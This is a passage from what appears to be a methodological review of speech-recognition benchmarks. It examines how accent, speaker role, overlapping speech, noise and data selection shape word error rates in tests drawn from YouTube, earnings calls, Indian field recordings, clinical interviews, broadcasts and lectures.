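The researchers began by choosing YouTube channels. The site has no reliable record of a speaker's accent, so they checked channel descriptions, titles, comments and information about the uploader, and kept a channel only if these consistently pointed to the accent they wanted. They favoured spontaneous conversation and rejected videos that were mainly reading or narration. They also dropped videos longer than an hour so that a few speakers wouldn't dominate.

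The researchers then rejected videos in which noise, distortion, music or overlapping voices made most of the speech unintelligible, but kept those with ordinary background noise, distant microphones or occasional overlap. An annotation company cut the remaining videos into pieces, mostly under ten seconds long, and transcribed them by hand. Finally, the researchers removed pieces that were in the wrong language, had transcripts that didn't match or were still too unclear to score.

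This screening makes the test easier than YouTube speech as a whole, possibly by more for some accents than others. If transcribers find Glaswegians harder to follow than Singaporeans, they will mark more of the Glaswegians' speech as unintelligible, and the hardest Scottish speech will drop out of the test. The transcripts also contain some mistakes. The company reported accuracy above 98%, but when a system's WER is only 7%, one or two wrong words per hundred in the transcripts could account for a noticeable part of it.

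Some collections select much more strongly for clear sound. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (2025) tests WhisperX, a version of Whisper, on slips of the tongue from 360 hours of podcasts that linguists had chosen partly for their high production quality. That makes sense for studying slips, but a good result on such podcasts would be little evidence of how well WhisperX transcribes a guest with a poor connection.

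Tu and colleagues preferred recent uploads, to reduce contamination. This matters because systems reproduce mistakes from VoxPopuli's old transcripts. Test transcripts can also be in the training data of the language model inside a speech system. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) compares systems whose language models had and hadn't seen the test sentences. Systems with models that had seen the sentences were more likely to generate them, although the two groups' errors looked much the same on inspection.

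Even a recent upload may resemble recordings a system was trained on. A podcast host may have hundreds of older episodes online, with the same voice, microphone and catchphrases, and some of those episodes may be in the training data. Lebryk and colleagues collected fresh audiobook recordings from 14 readers who had published nothing before the systems were trained, but few tests of podcasts could be that strict.

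### Labelling accents without asking the speaker

Accent labels are often the weakest part of a test built from recordings found online. One example is *Earnings-22* (Del Rio, Ha and colleagues, 2022), a set of 125 earnings calls, in which a company's managers present its results and answer analysts' questions. The calls last 119 hours and come from companies in 27 countries. Del Rio and colleagues labelled each call by the country of the company's headquarters, then grouped the countries into seven regions. They aimed for five randomly chosen calls per country. They searched specifically for calls from Nigeria and Ghana, and found one from Nigeria and four from Ghana.

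They then compared each region with the English-speaking countries, using a system from Rev, the transcription company where they worked. In a permutation test, they shuffled whole calls, rather than single utterances, between the two groups 100,000 times and counted how often chance produced a gap as large as the real one. The difference was significant for the Asian region (p = 0.004), for France, Italy and Greece together (p = 0.012), and for the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries (p = 0.035). With six comparisons, only the Asian result would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. The African result was not significant (p = 0.26), but five calls are too few to conclude that there was no gap.

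Del Río, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Accents in Speech Recognition through the Lens of a World Englishes Evaluation*, acknowledge that some speakers don't come from the company's country, and hope that using several calls per country will average this out. Averaging can't remove the problem, but mislabeled speakers usually make the measured gap between accents smaller than the true one. If the true gap is 10 points, and 30% of the speech in the "Asian" calls comes from people who sound like the comparison group, the measured gap will be 7 points. Rev's system had a WER of 8.7% for the English-speaking countries and 12.6% for the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking ones in this paper, so the true accent gap may be larger than the measured 3.9 points.

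The calls also differ in their phone lines, company names and jargon. In the Asian calls, the words that the systems missed most often included common ones, such as "part" and "there", which suggests that pronunciation contributed. But a single call can combine several causes. In *Earnings-21* (2021), an earlier collection, every system did much worse on one call that had both strong accents and poor sound. Leaving out that call changed which system came first.

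Software can also label accents. *SwissGPC v1.0* (2025), a collection of Swiss German podcasts, uses a dialect classifier that scored 0.88 over eight regions (on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect). Results were less encouraging in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of English dictation, where an accent classifier applied to four-second segments labelled 98% of whispered speech as US English. A classifier that falls back on US English when it is unsure would put some accented speakers in the comparison group. In the same test, 16 of the 25 messages labelled mostly South Asian had a fan running in the background, so the results can't separate the effect of accent from that of noise.

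### Six English accents on YouTube

Tu and colleagues tested 15 systems on their recordings of accented English. The table shows the lowest and median WER for each accent.

| Accent | Lowest WER | Median WER |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 7.0% | 9.2% |
| Filipino | 10.8% | 14.0% |
| Singaporean | 12.4% | 15.9% |
| Chinese | 13.0% | 17.3% |
| Japanese | 15.3% | 24.8% |
| Scottish | 23.7% | 33.9% |

Of the 15 systems, 14 had their lowest WER on Indian English. The exception was Microsoft's Azure, which had its highest WER, 33.0%, on that accent. Scottish English had the highest WER with 12 of the systems.

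Tu and colleagues conclude that large gaps remain between standard and accented English, but their accent recordings include no standard accent for comparison. The closest substitute is another part of the same test, which has English videos without accent labels on twelve specialist subjects, such as medicine and law. Whisper Large v3 had an average WER of 8.8% over the twelve subjects and 7.9% on Indian English. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had 6.6% and 7.0%. The Indian recordings were therefore about as easy to transcribe as the specialist videos, though technical vocabulary may have made those videos harder. Whisper's WERs on the other five accents ranged from 13.7% to 27.2%, so there probably is a gap between those accents and standard English.

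Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose models had the lowest WER on all six accents. The result is plausible, since Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B was also the most accurate system on AppTek's role-played calls, which have no connection to Alibaba. But the researchers chose the channels, the screening rules and the scoring, so a ranking by people with no stake in the result would be stronger evidence.

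The test also shows how much harder ordinary online speech can be to recognize than read speech. FLEURS, which uses read sentences, covers some of the same languages. The lowest WERs for Indonesian, from different systems, were 14.9% on YouTube and 2.9% on FLEURS. The gap was just as large within a single system. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had WERs of 22.9% and 2.9%, and Google's Chirp 3 had 20.0% and 3.4%. Chirp 3's gap was smaller for Thai, with 17.5% on YouTube and 10.4% on FLEURS. The two tests differ in vocabulary, formality, background noise and age as well as in whether people are reading, so the extra errors can't all be due to spontaneous speech.

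### Field recordings and internet audio in India

*Vimarsha* (Bhogale, Anand and colleagues, September 2026) combines recordings of recruited speakers with internet audio in one test. It has about 100 hours of speech in India's 22 scheduled languages (those listed in its constitution). For 43 of those hours, fieldworkers recorded 5,099 people from 356 districts reading aloud, answering prompts and talking in pairs over the phone. The other 56 hours come from public online videos.

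The field recordings have an average signal-to-noise ratio of 38.7 decibels, compared with 10.8 for the internet recordings. Every 10 decibels means a tenfold difference in power, so the voice is roughly 7,000 times as powerful as the background in the field recordings but only 12 times as powerful in the internet recordings.

All ten systems did worse on the internet audio. The best systems' error rates rose from about 10–15% to 27–34%, on a version of WER that accepts alternative spellings. The ranking also changed. Amazon's AWS Transcribe was competitive on the field recordings, at 12.2%, but its error rate tripled to 36.8% on the videos. The error rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe rose from 35.8% to 89.0%, and was above 150% on Assamese and Kannada. The averages aren't strictly comparable between systems, because Amazon's covers only 10 of the languages and OpenAI's 15.

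To make the videos hard, Bhogale and colleagues ran three recognition systems on each clip and kept the clips on which the systems disagreed most. They also kept clips in which a sound classifier detected noise, laughter or other difficult sounds, then sampled evenly over 86 kinds of sound. This finds a system's weaknesses efficiently, but it can't show how often those weaknesses matter. Suppose a system has a WER of 10% on nine clips out of ten and 50% on the tenth, with clips of equal length. Its WER is 14% on the whole collection but 50% on a test that keeps only the hard clips. The field recordings weren't filtered this way, so the difference between the two halves exaggerates the difference between recruited speakers and ordinary internet audio. Selecting clips by disagreement also misses those on which all three systems make the same mistake, which could happen with an accent that was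 absent from their training data.

Sampling each kind of sound equally gives unusual ones, such as yodelling and choirs, as much weight as common ones. It did uncover failures, such as Sarvam Audio's error rate of 177% on clips with children shouting, where the other systems stayed below 50%. But if the 56 hours are spread evenly, each kind of sound has only about 40 minutes of audio across 21 languages.

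Speakers' origins are known only for the field recordings. IndicConformer, the most accurate system on both halves, had error rates from 4.6% in Bharuch, in Gujarat, to 54.9% in Koppal, in northern Karnataka. Error rates can differ widely even within a state. In Hassan, in southern Karnataka, the rate was 18.2%. Bhogale and colleagues suggest that contact with Urdu and Marathi has changed the Kannada spoken in the north.

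The Kannada recordings average only about ten speakers and six minutes per district, so the figure for any one district is unreliable, especially the most extreme. But Gadag and Dharwad, which are close to Koppal, also had error rates of about 50%, and three neighbouring districts are unlikely to have such high rates by chance. A difference in the local fieldwork could explain them, for instance if the northern recordings contain more phone conversations. The district figures also come from a single system, and other systems may have trouble with different districts.

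Some of the researchers work for Sarvam AI, which makes two of the ranked systems, Saaras and Sarvam Audio. IndicConformer comes from AI4Bharat, the lead researchers' laboratory. Both groups specialise in Indian languages, so their systems may well deserve their places near the top, but the same caution applies as with Alibaba.

### Several people talking at once

Podcasts often have several guests, who interrupt each other. *MS-Bench* (He, Zi and colleagues, October 2026) examines how this affects speech recognition. It uses 33 hours of recordings, mainly in Chinese and English, from existing public and private collections. They include podcasts, live streams, meetings and dinner parties, with 2 to 14 speakers each. The researchers chose recordings to cover a wide range of conditions, so, as with Vimarsha's videos, the average error rates don't describe typical conversations.

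To isolate the effect of overlapping speech, one study compared utterances with no other voice over them to utterances in the same recording during which another person was talking at least half of the time. The microphone, the room and usually the speakers were therefore the same in both groups. With heavy overlap, the word error rate was 27 to 39 percentage points higher in the seven systems tested, and the share of utterances credited to the wrong person was 4 to 19 points higher. Part of the difference may be due to length, because heavily overlapped utterances are often brief, like "yeah" or "exactly", and short utterances are hard to recognize anyway.

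The effect of the number of speakers is harder to study, because larger groups tend to appear in different kinds of recordings. All the recordings with nine or more speakers came from one collection, so He and colleagues left them out. They compared each remaining recording with others from the same collection and adjusted for overlap. Recordings with more speakers tended to have more attribution errors in all six systems they could analyse this way, and the association was significant in four. Changes of speaker also caused attribution errors, but had no significant effect on how accurately the words were recognised.

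Overlapping speech raises error rates by far more than most differences between accents. If one accent's podcasts are interviews and another's are lively panels, the difference in overlap could easily affect error rates more than the difference in accent. MS-Bench doesn't list speakers' accents, so it can't show whether overlap causes more errors for speakers with some accents than for others.

### What podcasts and vlogs add to a test

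People who make podcasts and vlogs use their own equipment, edit their recordings and often add music. Cutting out hesitations makes speech easier to transcribe, but a careless cut can clip a word, and heavy noise reduction can distort the voice. The speech is often informal, with slang, private jokes and names that rarely appear in written text, and recordings made specifically for tests contain little speech of this kind.

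Test makers often discard some of the recordings they collect. In *Synthetic-to-Real Code-Switched ASR*, Paudel (2026) used 28 podcast episodes from YouTube to test recognition of conversations that mix Nepali and English, and discarded 233 of 13,277 clips because of background music or repeating sounds. Screening probably affects vlogs more. Tu and colleagues excluded videos dominated by narration, which would rule out many vlogs, since people often film first and add a voice-over later. Neither GigaSpeechBench nor MS-Bench reports separate results for vlogs, so there is little evidence about how accent affects recognition in them.

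Paudel's podcasts allow a rare comparison of hosts and guests. He used 20 regular hosts for development and 52 guests for the final test, so that no voice appeared in both. Before any adaptation, the system had a WER of 32.2% on the hosts and 35.7% on the guests. The hosts switched between Nepali and English more often, which should have made their speech harder to transcribe. They may have had better microphones or more practice at speaking clearly, but the difference is small enough that it could also be due to which people were recorded. A test with only hosts might still slightly underestimate the WER for guests.

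### Why Indian English is easy in one test and hard in another

Indian English had the fourth-highest average word error rate of the fourteen accents in Beck and colleagues' role-played calls, but it is the easiest to recognize of the six accents in GigaSpeechBench. Scottish English is hard to recognize in both.

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of accents. GigaSpeechBench has none of the accents that were easiest in the calls, such as Australian and General American. Among the four accents that appear in both tests, Indian has the lowest average WER in each. Beck and colleagues' Indian average also includes the 33.0% from Whisper v2. Without that system, the average falls from 13.9% to 12.2%, close to the figures for Mexican and Welsh speakers.

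The sizes of the gaps still disagree. Two systems were in both tests:

| Accent | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, calls | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, YouTube | Whisper v3, calls | Whisper v3, YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 10.3% | 7.0% | 11.9% | 7.9% |
| Singaporean | 10.9% | 12.4% | 18.0% | 14.0% |
| Chinese | 10.3% | 14.6% | 20.1% | 17.3% |
| Scottish | 11.1% | 24.3% | 17.3% | 27.2% |

Qwen's gap between Scottish and Indian speakers is less than 1 point in the calls and 17 points in the YouTube videos. Whisper's figures are harder to compare because software split the calls into segments while people split the videos, and the splitting method makes a big difference to Whisper but not to Qwen.

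Mistaken accent labels are an unlikely explanation. Qwen had a WER of 5.0% on General American callers. If its WER on Indian speakers were 10.3% on YouTube too, about 60% of the speech labelled "Indian" would have to come from people as easy to recognize as those Americans to bring the average down to 7.0%. Mislabelled speakers would probably also make the Scottish figure too low, not too high. However, a correct label can cover different groups of people. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that an earlier test of Indian accents has a "Nepali" category whose speakers all come from India.

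The choice of speakers is a more likely cause. Many Indians who publish videos in English could have used another language, so they are probably fluent and used to addressing foreigners, whereas Scots would mostly use English anyway. Speakers on channels that researchers can identify as Scottish from the title and comments may also exaggerate their accents, while Beck and colleagues' Scottish speakers may have toned theirs down, as people often do on the phone to strangers.

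A few unusual speakers could add to the difference. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026), CrisperWhisper's WERs for thirteen speakers ranged from 3% to 32%, and leaving out the speaker with the highest WER would lower the average from 9.9% to about 8%. Beck and colleagues had thirteen Indian and twelve Scottish speakers, and Tu and colleagues don't say how many they had.

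Audio quality could also produce a gap of this size. Most of the callers were in quiet homes, but Tu and colleagues don't report noise levels for each accent. If the Indian videos were mostly studio interviews and the Scottish ones were mostly filmed outdoors, accent might explain only a small part of the 17 points. The effect of topic is equally uncertain, because the callers all discussed the same kinds of business, while the YouTube speakers could discuss anything.

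Spelling may matter especially for the Scottish recordings. Beck and colleagues' transcribers wrote dialect pronunciations in standard spelling, while Tu and colleagues asked for the written form natural to each regional variety. If a transcriber wrote "cannae" and the system wrote "can't", the difference would count as an error.

The speakers and the sound seem the most likely causes, but separating their effects would require each speaker's WER and the noise level of each video. Without those figures, neither test can show how hard an accent is in general. A company that handles calls from India should give more weight to the call results, and one that captions Indian videos to the YouTube results.

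### Whose voices are missing

Some groups of speakers are almost absent from the internet recordings that researchers can use. Bhogale and colleagues found no usable online audio in Dogri, one of the 22 languages, and had to rely on fieldwork. Del Rio and colleagues have only one Nigerian call, for a country of more than 200 million people, and the speakers on earnings calls everywhere are managers and financial analysts. Paudel's podcast guests speak the colloquial Nepali of urban Kathmandu and discuss subjects such as education and business.

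Licences further limit which recordings can be used. Tu and colleagues used only material under a Creative Commons licence, which allows reuse, so their speakers come only from recordings whose uploaders chose such a licence.

Speech recognition systems may also make the most errors on the speakers missing from internet recordings. In the Vimarsha field recordings, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate more than 5 percentage points higher for people with no schooling than for graduates. The other systems tested showed little or no such difference. A test on internet audio couldn't have detected this gap, because the audio rarely comes with information about a speaker's education, and people who never went to school probably publish fewer videos.

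The internet has speech from some groups that are hard to recruit. GigaSpeechBench includes ten hours of English from children and ten from older adults, on which Whisper v3 had WERs of 21.2% and 16.7%. But people rarely publish their medical appointments or their calls to the bank, so a test built from public videos will contain few people of any accent speaking as patients or customers.

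## Recordings of people at work: lecturers, broadcasters, doctors and patients

Some clinics record their patients for research, and lecturers and broadcasters record many hours of speech at work. These recordings let researchers compare speakers by role as well as by accent. A speech recognizer can have very different error rates for two people with the same accent if only one prepared, sat near the microphone or spoke in long sentences.

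### Doctors' and patients' sides of a conversation

*Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) used twelve recordings of medical students examining actors who had learned the same case. One ceiling microphone picked up both people. Google's NotebookLM, which then ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, missed or misrecognized 7.2% of the actors' words and 1.9% of the students'. Most of the difference came from missed words, which made up 5.5% of the actors' speech and 1.2% of the students'.

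Turn length is one likely cause, because a short turn gives the system little context. The average consultation had 206 turns, or about 103 per person. The students spoke about 1,660 words and the actors playing patients 566, so a student's turn averaged about 16 words and a patient's between five and six.

Interruptions also contributed, but they can't explain the whole gap. About 16 errors per consultation occurred where the two people spoke at once. Even if all 16 were in the patient's words, the patients' error rate without them would still be 4.4%, more than twice the students'.

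Nolan and Burke tested the effect of sound quality by having other people re-enact six of the consultations from the transcripts, two to four feet from a microphone. The combined error rate for both roles fell from 3.2% to 1.0%. They attribute most of the improvement to the better sound, though working from a transcript may also have made the speech clearer.

Microphone placement can also favour one role. In *Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies* (2021), Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues recorded counselling sessions with two ceiling microphones, one aimed at the therapist's usual seat. They don't report errors by role, so the size of the advantage is unknown. *Challenges of developing a digital scribe to reduce clinical documentation burden* (2019) pointed out that neither person is likely to face the microphone in an ordinary consultation.

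Brief replies are a particular problem in medicine because "mm-hm" can mean yes and "uh-uh" no. A 2025 review, *The impact of using AI-powered voice-to-text technology for clinical documentation*, describes a test in which two students re-enacted 36 primary care consultations. Google's system had an overall WER of 11.8% and Amazon's 12.8%, but they got 41% and 57% of sounds like "mm-hm" wrong. When the sounds carried clinical information, the error rates were 95% and 99%. Overall WER can hide these failures, especially if normalisation removes "mm-hm" along with fillers such as "um".

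*Decoding disparities*, a 2024 study of Black and White patients talking with home-care nurses, found that Amazon's systems made more errors on "um", "uh" and "oh" when the patient was Black.

Medical terms are a particular difficulty in doctors' speech. In Nolan and Burke's recordings, they accounted for 15% of the word errors but 42% of the errors that changed the meaning. The students presumably said most of these terms, which may be why patients and students had similar numbers of meaning-changing errors per consultation (ten and nine), even though their overall accuracy differed.

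### Psychiatric interviews in English, Hindi and Kannada

Real patients may be ill, worried or unused to the doctor's language. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2025) tested eight systems on 162 interviews from an Indian psychiatric and neurological hospital, recorded on Android phones in busy wards and outpatient rooms. The interviews involved 7 clinicians and 110 patients; 54 were in English, 58 in Hindi and 50 in Kannada, a language of southern India.

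Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate system, with WERs of 14% in English, 19% in Hindi and 35% in Kannada. Whisper Large v3 had WERs of 47%, 72% and 99%. The comparison of doctors and patients uses only Saarika 2.5, a system from the Indian company Sarvam that was the most accurate of those that gave a time for each word. Its median WER was 56.8% for patients and 50.5% for doctors. The gap was about 3 points in the English interviews and 10 to 11 points in the Hindi and Kannada ones.

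Comparing people of the same gender in the same language gives a more mixed picture.

| Interviews | Doctors | Patients | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, women | 41% | 48% | +7 |
| Hindi, women | 45% | 55% | +10 |
| Hindi, men | 57% | 62% | +6 |
| Kannada, women | 67% | 72% | +5 |
| Kannada, men | 76% | 72% | −4 |

Patients had the higher error rate in four of the five comparisons. The paper's text says that male patients had the highest rate of the four role and gender groups, but in its table male doctors have a higher rate (65.6%) than male patients (63.2%). The table has no figure for male doctors in English, the language with the lowest error rates, so their overall rate is probably higher than it would be with English included. There were also only seven clinicians, so one or two people could account for any difference between male and female doctors.

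Another problem with the figures is that the median for all patients is 56.8%, while the medians for male and female patients are both above 62%. This is impossible if all three medians come from the same data, so the overall median may have been calculated differently from the other two.

Both roles also have higher error rates than the complete interviews. In English, Saarika's WER was 34.3% for whole recordings, 44.4% for doctors and 47.2% for patients. This is probably because the researchers used the system's word times to divide the transcript between the speakers. If a time is slightly wrong, a correctly recognized word can be assigned to the other person's turn, which adds an insertion there and a deletion in the correct turn. Both people have about the same number of turns, so these extra errors raise the WER more for whoever says less, which may often be the patient.

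Kumar and colleagues suggest several reasons for the role gap, including microphone placement, overlapping speech, local vocabulary and switching between languages. They also note that depression can slow speech and mania can speed it up. The study can't separate these causes. It also provides little evidence about accent, since 134 of the 162 interviews were with patients from southern India.

Patients without a degree had a WER of 43.2%, against 37.6% for graduates, but this gap partly reflects the mix of languages. Most patients in the English interviews were graduates, while few in the Hindi and Kannada interviews were. The gap was about 5 points in Kannada and 2 in Hindi, and in English, patients without a degree had a slightly lower WER than graduates (31.9% against 32.8%).

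### Therapy sessions in which patients did as well as therapists

In *Assessing the accuracy of automatic speech recognition for psychotherapy* (2020), Miner, Haque and colleagues tested Google's speech-to-text service on 100 counselling sessions from American colleges. The average WER was 25% for patients and 26% for therapists, which was not a significant difference. Kumar and colleagues incorrectly cite the paper as having found higher error rates for patients.

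The study had 100 patients and 78 therapists, so a few unusual clinicians are much less likely to have affected the result. Its standard deviations of 11 to 12 points imply a margin of error of about 3 points for the difference, so a gap as large as the 6 points in the Indian interviews is unlikely in this setting.

The results may differ because patients did different shares of the talking. The patients in therapy spoke 56% of the words, while Nolan and Burke's actors spoke 25%. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) uses 1,108 recordings of American primary care visits, in which the patients' share was about 45%. Patients' speech can therefore range from one-word answers to long personal stories. The therapy patients were also mostly students in their early twenties, whose speech may have been easier to recognize than that of older or sicker people.

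### Anchors and occasional speakers in French broadcasts

*Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance* (Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier, 2019) tested whether differences in role could explain a gap in error rates between men and women. It used 70 hours of French radio and television with 1,268 speakers. The recognition system was an older, three-part type trained on about 100 hours of prepared speech, mostly news, so its error rates are out of date, but the comparison is still useful.

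Garnerin and colleagues defined "anchors" as people with more than 1% of both a programme's turns and its speaking time, and occasional speakers as those below 1% on both. The average word error rate was 30.8% for anchors and 42.2% for occasional speakers. It was 34.3% for men and 42.9% for women.

Unequal access to roles can produce a gender gap by itself. Suppose a system has the WERs above for anchors and occasional speakers, whatever their gender, and half of the men but only a fifth of the women are anchors:

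Men: (0.5 × 30.8%) + (0.5 × 42.2%) = 36.5%

Women: (0.2 × 30.8%) + (0.8 × 42.2%) = 39.9%

Women would have a WER 3.4 points higher, although the system works equally well for men and women in the same role.

Differences in role can't explain much of the 8.6-point gap between women and men. To produce all of it, the share of anchors would have to be about 75 percentage points higher among men than among women. The paper gives women's share of each role only for the training recordings, where the difference was small: women were 29% of anchors and 34% of occasional speakers. Among occasional speakers alone, women had a WER of 49.0% and men 38.6%, a gap of 10.4 points, which is larger than the overall gap.

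Among anchors, the difference between men and women was not significant, and both had a median WER of 21%. Garnerin and colleagues suggest that this was because the system adapted to each voice. Anchors supplied plenty of speech for it to adapt to, which could compensate for the shortage of women in the training data, where women had 23% of the speaking time. Occasional speakers supplied much less. The researchers say that running the system without adaptation would test this explanation, but they didn't do so.

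Preparation is another possible cause. In spontaneous programmes, mostly debates and entertainment, the WER was 61.3% for women and 46.5% for men, while in prepared programmes there was no significant difference. If occasional speakers appeared mostly in debates and anchors mostly in news, some of the apparent effect of role would be due to preparation. The paper doesn't compare men and women in the same role and kind of programme, though matching or regression could have allowed this.

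The definition of an anchor is also rather loose. It depends on how much someone speaks, not on their job, so the only guest on a long interview programme would count as an anchor.

### Lecturers in India

Comparing only lecturers keeps the speaking role roughly the same. For *A Deep Dive into the Disparity of Word Error Rates* (2023), Rai, Jaiswal and Mukherjee collected 9,860 lectures by 332 teachers from NPTEL, a government-funded programme of online courses from India's leading technical institutes. The videos total 8,740 hours and contain no discussion with students. They tested YouTube's automatic captions and a small version of Whisper. Newer systems have since overtaken both. The table gives the lowest and highest median WERs for YouTube.

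| Comparison | Lowest WER | Highest WER |
|---|---|---|
| Home region | North, 13.6% | South, 15.4% |
| Start of career | 1981–1990, 13.3% | 1980 or earlier, 15.9% |
| Speech rate | Fast, 13.9% | Slow, 15.3% |
| Subject | Non-engineering, 13.5% | Engineering, 14.8% |

The regional gap was less than 2 percentage points, while average error rates by subject ranged from 10% in agriculture to 20% in computer science. If southern teachers taught more of the difficult subjects, that alone could produce the gap, and the paper doesn't adjust for subject. Region is also an imperfect label for accent. The researchers took it from teachers' CVs or, if necessary, guessed it from surnames. They also treated each teacher's 30 or so lectures as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

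Captions had the most errors for the teachers with the longest careers, so experience of public speaking doesn't guarantee better recognition. Rai and colleagues suggest that these teachers used more fillers, such as "um" and "okay", and wrote on noisy blackboards. But if the captions left out the fillers, the extra errors should be mostly deletions. Deletions were only slightly more common for this group than for the newest teachers (2.2% against 1.9%), while substitutions differed more (8.0% against 6.9%). Blackboard noise or changes in older voices seem more likely explanations.

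The result for speech rate may partly reflect faulty transcripts. The researchers calculated speed by dividing the number of words in the human transcript by the lecture's length. If the transcriber left out some words, the lecture would seem slower than it was, and each omitted word that the system correctly recognized would count as an insertion error. Insertions account for most of the difference between slow and fast lectures (4.9% against 3.7%), as would be expected if words were missing from the transcripts. Rai and colleagues instead suggest that long syllables lead the systems to add words. Checking the transcripts of a few slow lectures would help to decide between the two explanations.

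### Native and second-language lecturers

*Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (Kuhn, Kersken and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven services on university lectures given in English by native and second-language speakers. The test, run in June 2023, used three-minute clips of 30 speakers from each group, half of them women. The average WER was 7.0% for native speakers and 10.2% for second-language speakers. Every service did worse on the second-language speakers, by between 0.4 percentage points (Whisper Large v2) and 8 percentage points (Google's service).

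The gap measured for Whisper may be too small because two people made the reference transcripts by correcting Whisper's own drafts. If they missed some of its mistakes, they probably missed more in speech that was hard to follow. The PAREDA recordings described earlier had the same problem.

The researchers wanted to measure accuracy in fairly good conditions, so they left out strong accents, poor sound, exchanges with the audience and writing on a board. They also excluded second-language speakers from countries where English is an official language, such as India and Nigeria. The 3-point gap therefore applies to fluent stretches of lecturing by people who were easy to understand, and it could be larger for a full lecture with questions from students. Live captions are also less accurate than transcripts of complete recordings. On the English clips and a sample of audiobooks, the services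 that offered live transcription had an average WER of 10.9% on streamed audio and 9.4% on complete files.

Newer tests of lectures give little information about accents. *Pisets* (2026) tests Whisper-based systems on seven recordings of Russian academic lectures, which include the sound of chalk. A version of Whisper adapted for Russian was slightly less accurate than the original on these recordings but more accurate when the researchers added noise. Seven recordings are too few to compare accents. *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (October 2026) tests public talks on a collection of TED talks from 2018 and non-native English on a different collection, so it can't show how well the system recognizes a non-native lecturer.

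### Why workplace recordings can't isolate the effect of role

Workplace recordings show how systems perform when the speech matters to the people involved. If a system misses an "uh-uh" in a consultation, the patient's notes could list a symptom the patient denied. Many of these recordings are private, so they are less likely to be in a system's training data, but other researchers cannot test newer systems on them.

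Nobody assigns these roles at random. Doctors have more education than most of their patients, broadcasters may get their jobs partly because they speak clearly, and a university may hire lecturers from some regions more often than others. A difference in recognition accuracy between roles therefore reflects both the role and the people who hold it. Adjusting for age, education and accent can remove only part of the effect of who holds the role.

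Role-played recordings can separate the effect of the role from that of the speaker if people swap roles. Two speakers could play doctor and patient, then exchange both parts and seats and play a similar case. The difference between each person's two recordings would show the effect of the role, including where the doctor or patient usually sits. Repeating the exercise without changing seats would separate the effect of the seat from the other effects of the role. Nolan and Burke's actors always played patients and their students always played doctors, so their result still depends partly on the individuals.

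### Role labels that a test should include

A job title isn't enough to describe a speaker's role. A useful test would record at least the following for each speaker.

| Label | Reason to record it |
|---|---|
| Role on this occasion, such as lecturer, student, doctor or patient | Allows comparison of accents within the same role |
| Main task, such as asking, answering or explaining | Distinguishes a patient giving brief answers from one telling a long story |
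| Preparation: read, planned or improvised | Separates the effect of being an anchor from that of having a script |
| Experience in the role | Allows a test of whether practice helps |
| Microphone distance and direction, and whether the speaker has a separate track | Shows whether the equipment favoured one role |
| Roles and accents of the other speakers | People adjust their speech to their listeners |

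If the reference transcript gives the start and end of every turn, researchers can calculate turn length, overlap and each person's share of the words from it, so these don't need separate labels.

People should assign the role labels by listening, because software often confuses speakers. NotebookLM made attribution errors in about 7% of the turns in Nolan and Burke's consultations. In seven of the sessions that Flemotomos and colleagues used for testing, their software mixed up the two voices so badly that it could not tell which was the therapist's. Such mistakes can make the measured difference between roles too small and can also be dangerous in practice. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a 2026 review of software that drafts medical notes, warns that a clinician's question may end up in the transcript as the patient's statement. Even with every word transcribed correctly,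 the notes could then attribute to the patient a symptom that only the doctor had mentioned.

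## Experiments that change one factor: added noise and altered training data

At work, the speaker, the role and the room all vary together, so their effects are hard to separate. Researchers can isolate one factor by adding a measured amount of noise, echo or phone compression to a recording and running the same system on both versions. The speaker, the words and the original microphone are identical, so any rise in WER comes from the alteration. Comparing the rise across accents shows whether the alteration affects some more than others. Researchers can also keep the recordings the same and change the system, for example by training it on different speakers.

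### Equal harm and unequal harm

Suppose a system has a WER of 5% on accent A and 10% on accent B in quiet recordings. Researchers add noise, and A's WER rises to 10%. The table shows three possible results for B.

| B's WER in noise | Rise for A | Rise for B | Gap in noise | Ratio in noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points | 1.5 |
| 20% | 5 points | 10 points | 10 points | 2.0 |
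| 25% | 5 points | 15 points | 15 points | 2.5 |

In quiet, the gap was 5 points and the ratio 2.0. Accent and noise interact if the effect of one depends on the other:

interaction = (rise for B) − (rise for A)

If B's WER rises to 15%, the interaction is zero because noise has added the same number of points to both groups' WERs, although the ratio between them has fallen. If it rises to 20%, the interaction is 5 points but the ratio is unchanged, so a regression on log WER would find no interaction. If it rises to 25%, B's WER has increased more than the other group's in both points and proportion. A test with only noisy recordings can't distinguish these effects from a gap that already existed in quiet.

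Jin and colleagues added white noise to their recordings of research discussions. The word error rate (WER) of OpenAI's Whisper service rose by 4.3 percentage points for the Australian speaker and 5.1 for the Indian speaker, so the noise harmed recognition of both about equally. When they instead played the recordings at 1.5 times the original speed, the WER rose by 7.8 and 5.2 points, respectively. Each accent had one speaker, so these figures only illustrate how to compare the effects across accents.

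### Accents in added noise

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on a larger scale in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*. They ran nine systems on about 43,000 clips from Common Voice and Fair-Speech, then repeated the test under twelve conditions: noise, echo, inserted silence and deleted stretches of sound, each at three strengths. They report results by accent for Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR 1.7B at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, where the voice is ten times as powerful as the noise.

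| Accent | Clips | Clean | With noise | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 51 | 8.0% | 11.5% | 3.5 |
| Indian | 511 | 7.8% | 11.3% | 3.5 |
| US | 1,193 | 5.8% | 7.4% | 1.6 |
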